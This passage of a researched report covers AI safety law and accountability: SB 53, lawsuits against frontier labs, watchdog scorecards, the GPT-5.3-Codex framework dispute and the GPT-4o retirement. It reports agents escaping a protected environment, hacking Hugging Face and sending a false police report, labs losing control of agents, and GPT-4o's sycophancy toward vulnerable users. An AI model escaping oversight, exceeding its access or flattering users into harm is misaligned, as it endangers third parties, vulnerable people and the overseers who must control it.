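SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, including how it protects its models' weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If the developer changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

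The company writes these rules itself, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow them. If its framework promises an outside test before any release that crosses a biological threshold, the attorney general can fine it for skipping the test. There is little to enforce if the framework only promises to "consider" a test, so companies have some incentive to make vague promises. A watchdog's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex soon raised the question of what such a promise requires.

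Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The definition of these incidents is fairly narrow. It includes a loss of control that injures somebody and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent hacking a website without hurting anybody may not count.

The law also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. They can tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and can sue if the company retaliates. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Other employees who discover a danger have less protection under this law.

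### Who shaped SB 53

The whistleblower rules are the part of the new bill that advocates can most credibly claim credit for. In February 2025, before the expert group had published anything, the bill consisted almost entirely of these rules and a plan for a public computing centre, both from SB 1047. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored SB 1047, kept both proposals before the legislature after the veto by sponsoring the new bill with another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project.

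The governor's experts recommended more public disclosure, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener credited their report when he added the duties on frameworks and incidents in July. SB 1047 had already included a written protocol and incident reports, but now experts chosen by Newsom had endorsed these ideas, including one who had opposed the earlier bill. That probably made it much easier for him to sign.

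Companies influenced what the law left out. In July the bill required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed this requirement in September, when industry groups were lobbying against the bill. The experts had favoured outside checks on companies' claims, so the change is unlikely to have come from them. Anthropic published its own plan for transparency rules two days before Wiener's July amendments, and it endorsed SB 53 in September. The plan and the bill are similar, but two days is too short for one to have inspired the other, and Anthropic had probably discussed the subject with legislators for months.

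OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. The final law partly does this by letting officials accept federal incident reports in place of state ones. That August, OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in its litigation with Musk and demanded his messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Calvin denied that Musk was, and saw the demand as intimidation.

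### Copies in other states, and threats to them

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. Alex Bores, whom the AI industry's political network later attacked, sponsored it with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed it in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. That version of the RAISE Act banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

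Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The act was not originally based on SB 53, and the rewrite weakened it by dropping the ban and cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final version is still stricter than California's law in some ways. For example, companies have only 72 hours to report an incident.

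Connecticut's May 2026 law is less closely connected to SB 53. It protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions*, but it also covers AI companions and hiring tools, which SB 53 does not.

Elon Musk's xAI is challenging AB 2013, a separate California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates the company's freedom of speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling broad enough to overturn other disclosure rules, and SB 53 consists largely of such rules. A lower court refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) records that 28 scholars and civil society groups joined a brief defending the law on appeal.

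In a similar dispute, the Justice Department moved in April 2026 to join xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado has since adopted a version that is much easier for companies to follow. State politicians had wanted to soften the law before xAI sued, so it is unclear how much the suit contributed to the change.

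### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that filed the brief defending AB 2013.

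The plaintiffs want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had when the suit was filed. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The companies could keep selling their existing models. A judge who granted the order would have to decide what "more capable" means, which is unclear when a new model writes better code than the last one but gives worse medical advice.

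No statute forbids anybody to build superintelligence, so the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. It prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- making AI systems that improve themselves
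- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may lose control of

They also call this conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the health or property of a whole community. California courts have applied the term to products before. In 2017 an appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. But local governments brought that case, and the paint had already poisoned children.

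Since 2004, a private group suing under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that the practice it challenges cost it money or property. According to Swenson, the nonprofits argue that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harm the companies' models could cause. A good precedent for this argument is a 2023 ruling in which the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies. The court did not count time spent preparing the lawsuit.

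The companies can still dispute the facts. Activists founded Irreplaceable only in August 2026, so the defendants may ask what other work it had to give up. Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971, should find it easier to show that it diverted staff from other work because of AI.

### Using the companies' own warnings

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents that AI agents have already caused. In July 2026, hundreds of agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI did not notice for days. Other agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

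They then quote the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction". Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it, so the companies will have difficulty dismissing the danger as science fiction. Altman's quotation is more than ten years old and sounds like a joke, and Amodei's is about AI as a whole, including other people's models. Stronger evidence comes from the papers Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, in which it told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies have to be truthful in such documents, although their lawyers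 also tend to list every risk they can think of.

Relying on these warnings has a drawback for campaigners. If a judge stops a company because its leaders spoke openly about risk, leaders of other companies will have a reason to keep quiet, even though SB 53 was supposed to get more information out of them.

### The suit's chances

Lawyers were sceptical of suits over existential risk before the nonprofits filed, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* summed up their view as "not so fast". *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary rather than a legal opinion, found the evidence of real safety problems persuasive but the case for the order the nonprofits seek much harder to make. Hetzscholdt points out that developers may be able to control a system adequately without understanding everything inside it, as people do with aircraft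 and medicines.

An AI safety advocate in Hawaii named Hunt had earlier asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company took more precautions. In September 2025 the judge dismissed the case because Hunt lacked standing, the right to bring it, as Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records. The judge allowed Hunt to rewrite four of the five claims. The California nonprofits have a better chance of establishing standing, because state courts have their own rules on it and the Aetna decision helps them.

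They will have more trouble getting the order. The hacking incidents are their best evidence of unlawful conduct, but the models involved were already built, and the order would not take them off the market. A judge who accepted the evidence could choose a much narrower remedy, such as requiring better isolation during tests. California judges can also refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to set complicated economic policy. The companies may also argue that the legislature considered this subject in SB 53 and chose disclosure instead of a ban.

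State governments are in a stronger position because they can usually sue to protect the public without having lost anything themselves. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked in September for an order barring it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). On 14 October, eight more states filed coordinated suits over harm to ChatGPT users (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These states also want limits on models that improve themselves.

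Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, no defendant had answered in court and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. In response to Florida, an OpenAI spokesman said that the company had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that safety policies should apply to the whole industry, not just one company. OpenAI might argue the same against the nonprofits, though they have partly addressed the second point by suing five companies.

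AI users in Florida and California have made the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A court order would give the companies some protection from this claim, because a company that obeys a judge is not conspiring with its rivals.

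### What a suit can achieve without a win

If the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. In this stage, called discovery, they could learn whether safety staff objected to a release or how much a company knew about its agents' behaviour before the public did. Under SB 53, outsiders see only what a company decides to put in its framework and reports, and the company can black out trade secrets.

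A lawsuit can make evidence public before a verdict, as the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft shows. In September 2026, newly unsealed documents revealed figures and motives (Parekh, 2026, *New revelations in human & AI 'Fair Use' data tug of war*), but this came almost three years after the newspaper sued. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that the Times and other publishers have also accused OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of hiding, for two years, tools that could search its training data. Judges also often keep sensitive documents secret. A case that takes three years to produce evidence will come too late to inform many decisions about models that companies replace every few months.

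A company may settle to avoid discovery, and a settlement can include promises that no judge would have imposed, such as outside tests before release. Suits also put pressure on legislators. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) made this point about suits over chatbots and self-harm, which reached court while Congress was still debating. But a clear defeat could hurt later plaintiffs, especially if an appeals court narrowed the rule that lets nonprofits sue over diverted resources.

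### Applying the test of influence

SB 1047 did not change any release decisions, because it never became law. Its sponsors did get it through both houses despite opposition from most of the industry, and Newsom committed to finding an alternative when he vetoed it. Opponents have good grounds to claim credit for the veto, since his reasons resembled some of theirs, but he also had his own interest in keeping a large industry in the state. Anthropic's influence on the text is the best documented, because it listed its objections publicly and Wiener then made many of the changes it wanted.

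SB 53 changed what companies have to do, and the nonprofits that sponsored it deserve much of the credit. Without them there would have been no SB 1047 to veto, and probably no expert group. The leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mainly made it harder to abandon or ignore them. It has had less effect on releases, and there is little sign that any company has withheld a model because of it. New York has followed California, which makes the rules more likely to survive unless the courts or Congress overturn both laws.

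It is too early to judge the effect of the November suit. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models 18 days after the nonprofits sued, but the timing may be a coincidence. Amodei said the pause was needed for safety measures to catch up, and he had been calling for a slowdown since September. OpenAI mentioned its pause in training when answering Florida, but it had its own hacking incidents to deal with, so that pause is also weak evidence that lawsuits work. Discovery might eventually show whether lawyers' warnings influenced either decision.

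## Watchdogs that hold companies to their own safety promises

SB 53 lets California's attorney general fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, but somebody has to notice the breach first. Watchdog nonprofits do much of this work by checking companies' conduct against laws or the companies' own promises and publishing the results. University researchers and journalists often do the same. None of them can stop a release, so they depend on companies caring about a bad grade or on officials acting on what they find.

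### Turning a promise into a score

Watchdogs usually start with a public promise, which companies tend to word in general terms. They break it into items specific enough to check, look for evidence on each, add up the results and publish them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do.

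Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 items, using the White House's own words. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three items: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. A company earned one point for an item if it had published enough evidence that it was doing what it had promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers counted only what companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports.

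Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the team blamed much of it on the wording of the commitments. Companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, for instance, without saying what that meant.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three items, two other companies met one, and 11 met none.

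A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and describing security in detail may help thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made audio and images, partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

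The scores therefore measure disclosure better than safety. They also cannot show how much the promises achieved, because a company might have done the same things without promising to.

### The AI Safety Index

A regular index gives companies more reason to improve their scores than a one-off study does, because it can embarrass them again. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has graded AI companies since 2024. In the first edition, Anthropic got the highest grade of the six companies, a C, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

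The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. Seven outside experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
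| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small differences can change a grade. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02 points. The companies did worst on plans to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing a similar catastrophe, where the highest grade was D+.

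Wang and colleagues tried to leave as little as possible to judgement, whereas the index relies on its panel's judgement. This lets the panel distinguish a serious safety framework from a token one, which a yes-or-no item cannot do well, but it also makes the panel's independence more important. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a sponsor of both California safety bills. Most of the other experts are university professors. The scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

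There is little evidence that a company has changed a practice because of its grade. The clearest example is that five leading companies answered the index's own survey for the first time, which the institute announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The index clearly caused that change, since the survey is part of it, but the companies only disclosed more about what they were already doing. Meta's grade rose between the last two editions, but four other companies' grades fell, so bad publicity evidently does not push every company to improve.

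Scorecards may have more effect through the people who use them. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index of how well technology companies respect users' rights, run by the nonprofit Ranking Digital Rights. Interviews with companies and civil society groups suggested that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. It did not publish a system card (Google calls it a model card), which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with Google's earlier promises. In 2023 Google had told the White House that it would publish safety reports on its most powerful new models. It had made similar promises under a code of conduct from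 the G7 group of wealthy democracies and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it also agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing its models.

Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". It did not answer questions about whether British or American government institutes had also tested it. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that companies unable to keep even their most basic promises were releasing models too quickly.

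About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card, which one AI governance expert called "meager". In May it said a more detailed report would follow once the final version was fully available, and a longer one appeared in late June. Google had labelled the March release a "preview", so it could argue the full report was not yet due. But the public could already use the model, and a report on its dangers would have been most useful before people had access.

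On 29 August, 60 British legislators from several parties accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter. PauseAI had organised the letter, and its members had asked their MPs to sign. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the legislators asked Google to:

- count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it
- publish safety evaluations for every future release on a set timetable
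- name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, and say when they did so

Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. This was more than it had said in April, but it gave no dates, so readers still could not tell whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 before its release. Google also did not accept the legislators' definition of deployment or agree to a timetable.

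If a strict deadline requires a report on launch day, employees may rush their tests, and a careful report a month later could be more useful. However, a company can publish a short summary at launch to show which tests it has finished, and add the details later. Without that summary, outsiders cannot tell whether the company finished its tests before launch and only the report is late.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

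At most, Google had broken a voluntary promise. By the time OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, SB 53 had been in force for a month, so a similar breach could bring a fine.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI concluded in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it could not rule out the model automating such attacks from start to finish.

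Under the framework, a High rating calls for protections against both misuse by customers and misalignment. Misalignment here means the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding its abilities while they use it inside the company. The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment protections. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

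OpenAI read the same words differently. It said it needed these protections only if a model combined a High cybersecurity rating with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. The two readings differ only for a model that is good at hacking but cannot work alone for long, which is how OpenAI saw GPT-5.3-Codex.

The best evidence against OpenAI's position is in its own system card, where the company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating was enough. OpenAI was already monitoring its employees' use of the model, but it checked their sessions only afterwards and conceded that this would not meet its standard for protection against misalignment. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI came close to admitting the breach.

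The system card is less conclusive about autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. US government testers saw the model make progress on hacking tasks for tens of hours, which looks like autonomy. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's internal safety advisers agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

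Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the framework was unambiguous and OpenAI had failed to follow it. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release. That is reasonable, because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have changed it at any time. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear clause against the party that drafted it. Nobody yet knows whether a California judge would treat a safety framework the same way.

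### What the attorney general did

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The dispute might have ended there, but in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents used models newer than GPT-5.3-Codex and operated without human direction for days.

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that these models plainly had the autonomy that OpenAI said its February model lacked. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Nolan quotes him asking where the safeguards were now. The attack shows that even under OpenAI's narrower reading, the company probably needed the disputed protections within five months. It does not prove that the February complaint was right, because it is weak evidence of what an older model could do.

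Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September after the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, four days after the nonprofits filed their own suit there. He wants financial penalties and a court order to stop OpenAI's dangerous practices.

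In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

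Bonta brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, as the nonprofits had. A judge could therefore punish OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack without deciding the main question of the February dispute, which was what SB 53 requires when a company's framework has two plausible readings.

### Whether scoring makes companies promise less

Scorecards could make companies more cautious about promising anything. If a company makes ten promises and keeps seven, a watchdog that scores it on the share of promises kept will give it 70%. The company can then raise its score to 100% by withdrawing the three promises it broke, without making anyone safer.

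Good scorecards limit this problem. Wang and colleagues judged every company against the same text, which no company could edit. The AI Safety Index grades both the content of safety frameworks and how well companies follow them, so a company that weakens its framework risks a lower grade.

Companies have nevertheless weakened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework to let it relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The July 2026 index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds. The panel accused them of "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

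Competition explains this retreat better than scoring does. A promise to pause is easy to keep while a company's models are far from the threshold, but it becomes hard to keep when they get close and rivals will not stop. A company that cared mainly about its grade would have kept the pledge, because the panel was bound to notice its removal.

Much of the vagueness, including that of the 2023 commitments, also predates the scorecards. In its framework, OpenAI pledges to halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level, which for hacking can mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in well-defended systems. After the Hugging Face attack, several safety experts thought the models had reached this level. Johnston agreed, but conceded that OpenAI could dispute whether the flaws were severe enough.

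GPT-5.3-Codex gives the objection more support. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it would revise its framework to require protections against misalignment only for models that also had long-range autonomy. The new rule would be clearer but cover fewer models. The Midas Project cannot have caused this, because OpenAI announced the plan with the model, before the group complained about the release. SB 53 may have contributed by making such promises enforceable. However, OpenAI's next major system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, still had a section on misalignment and internal use.

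A legal minimum would solve more of the problem than better scoring. Johnston complained that SB 53 requires little more than that companies write a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments state the exact goal of each commitment and what evidence would show that a company had met it. Companies could then gain little by writing vaguer promises of their own.

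### What the watchdogs changed

No company in these cases delayed or withdrew a model because of a watchdog. Google published its model card after critics and reporters had asked for it, but the company had said on 2 April that one was coming. The questions may have led Google to publish sooner. The legislators' letter came two months after the longer report, so at most it prompted Google's statement about British testing.

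OpenAI stood by the release of GPT-5.3-Codex and its reading of the framework. But The Midas Project got the company to defend that reading publicly, which will make it harder for OpenAI to claim later that a highly autonomous model needs no such protections.

Bonta's suit is the most serious action against any of these companies, and he argues, as the Midas Project did, that OpenAI broke its own rules. But his investigation began after the Hugging Face attack, seven months after the group's complaint. His office also already knew OpenAI well. Bonta announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that he had won safety concessions after investigating the company's restructuring for a year and a half. He would probably have sued over the attack even if no watchdog had complained in February.

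## GPT-4o: users who wanted a withdrawn model back

Customers can press an AI company to keep an old model, just as watchdogs press companies to take more care before releasing new ones. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because users complained. OpenAI removed the model again in February 2026 and did not bring it back, even though users protested more than they had the first time.

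### The reversal of August 2025

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech. Wu (2026) calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. During the launch demonstration, the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

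Users complained on X under the hashtag #keep4o and on Reddit, where one post accusing OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Complaints quickly filled Sam Altman's Reddit question-and-answer session about GPT-5. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that some subscribers cancelled.

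Altman soon promised that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month, could keep using GPT-4o. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* reported that the reversal came less than 24 hours after the removal, but Platformer dated Altman's announcement to Sunday 10 August. By 12 August the model was a standard option for all paying customers, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users did not get it back.

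OpenAI's leaders openly said that users had made them reconsider. Altman wrote that the company had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath that withdrawing the model so abruptly had been "a miss" (Heath 2025, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). He was surprised by how attached people were to a model's personality.

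OpenAI did not promise to keep GPT-4o permanently. Altman said that the company would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models, according to Roth in *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5*. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

### Why users wanted it

Some users credited GPT-4o with helping them through a crisis. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. His account appears in *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. A petition supporter with a spinal cord injury wrote that the model had helped her start writing again.

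Other users depended on GPT-4o for work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts made on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed emotional attachment and 13% described practical dependence, with some overlap. One creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

Many users also resented having no choice. Lai found that 52% of posts describing the change in strongly coercive terms, such as "forced", also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Only 31 posts fell into the first group, so Lai treated the result as suggestive. The campaigners later cited it as proof that their revolt was "mathematically predictable", which overstates what so few posts can show.

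Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an adequate substitute; a post could count under two of these. The percentages are approximate because Wu used a language model to classify the posts and compared its coding of reasons with only one human coder's, on 200 posts.

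*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about what the newer models could do. Grief was plainly part of it, but a grieving user can still be right that a replacement does a particular job worse. The complaints about notice and choice would also be reasonable from someone with no attachment to the model.

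### Flattery and alleged harm

GPT-4o's warmth was closely tied to its worst fault, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with users and praise them whether or not they deserve it. People involved told the Journal that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of answers and trained updates to the model on their choices. Users often like answers that flatter them, so this method can reward flattery.

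An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o's sycophancy obvious. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. Expert testers had told OpenAI before the launch that the model "felt slightly off". The company released the update anyway because users who tried it had responded well, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. After a public outcry, OpenAI returned to an earlier version, but that version was sycophantic too.

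By February 2026 OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits, which a California judge had just consolidated. The suits involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed another person. One mother alleged that GPT-4o had coached her child towards suicide. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and said most involved GPT-4o.

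Those cases do not show how often the model caused harm. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for more than a year, so it would appear in most cases from that period even if it were no more dangerous than other models. People already in distress may also have been more likely to confide in it. A comparison with OpenAI's other models is stronger evidence against it. GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score among them when the company retired it, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

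OpenAI tried to reduce the danger without withdrawing GPT-4o. In September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Campaigners complained that they were paying for a model they could not reliably use. At a public Q&A in late October, Altman said some users loved GPT-4o and it had harmed others. He promised that paying adults would keep access, at least for now.

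### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Campaigners thought 15 days was far less than the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. In November a spokesperson had said the company had no schedule for the removal, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported.

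OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o in August because some subscribers needed more time to change how they worked and preferred its conversational style. It said their feedback had since shaped two newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure understates how popular the model was among people who could use it. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the movement objected that OpenAI had counted about 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts without access to GPT-4o. On that total, 0.1% is 800,000 people. If one user in 20 paid, those 800,000 would make up 2% of paying users. Subscribers also had to select the model again for every new chat, which probably reduced its use. Even so, most subscribers had probably switched to other models.

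The movement demanded renewed access, an apology and publication of the model's weights. It also released its own survey of 604 users, in which 75% said GPT-4o had increased their human connections and 1% reported worse social outcomes. People whom the model had harmed were probably less likely to answer, so the results show that many supporters believed GPT-4o helped them, but not how it affected users in general.

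More than 20,000 people signed petitions before the removal. Fortune (2026) reported that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived in the live chat when Altman appeared on a podcast on 6 February. The campaigners threatened to cancel their subscriptions together on 13 February, and Wu found that posting under the hashtag peaked around that day.

OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal, but business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and software developers could still reach some versions through the API. OpenAI will close the last of those on 14 January 2027, according to its list of model retirements. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that a campaigner was still asking for the model's weights in October 2026. He compared this to asking for a cooked dish without the recipe, because he did not want the training data or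 methods.

### Why the results differed

The company, the model and the main demand were the same in both episodes, but much else had changed.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
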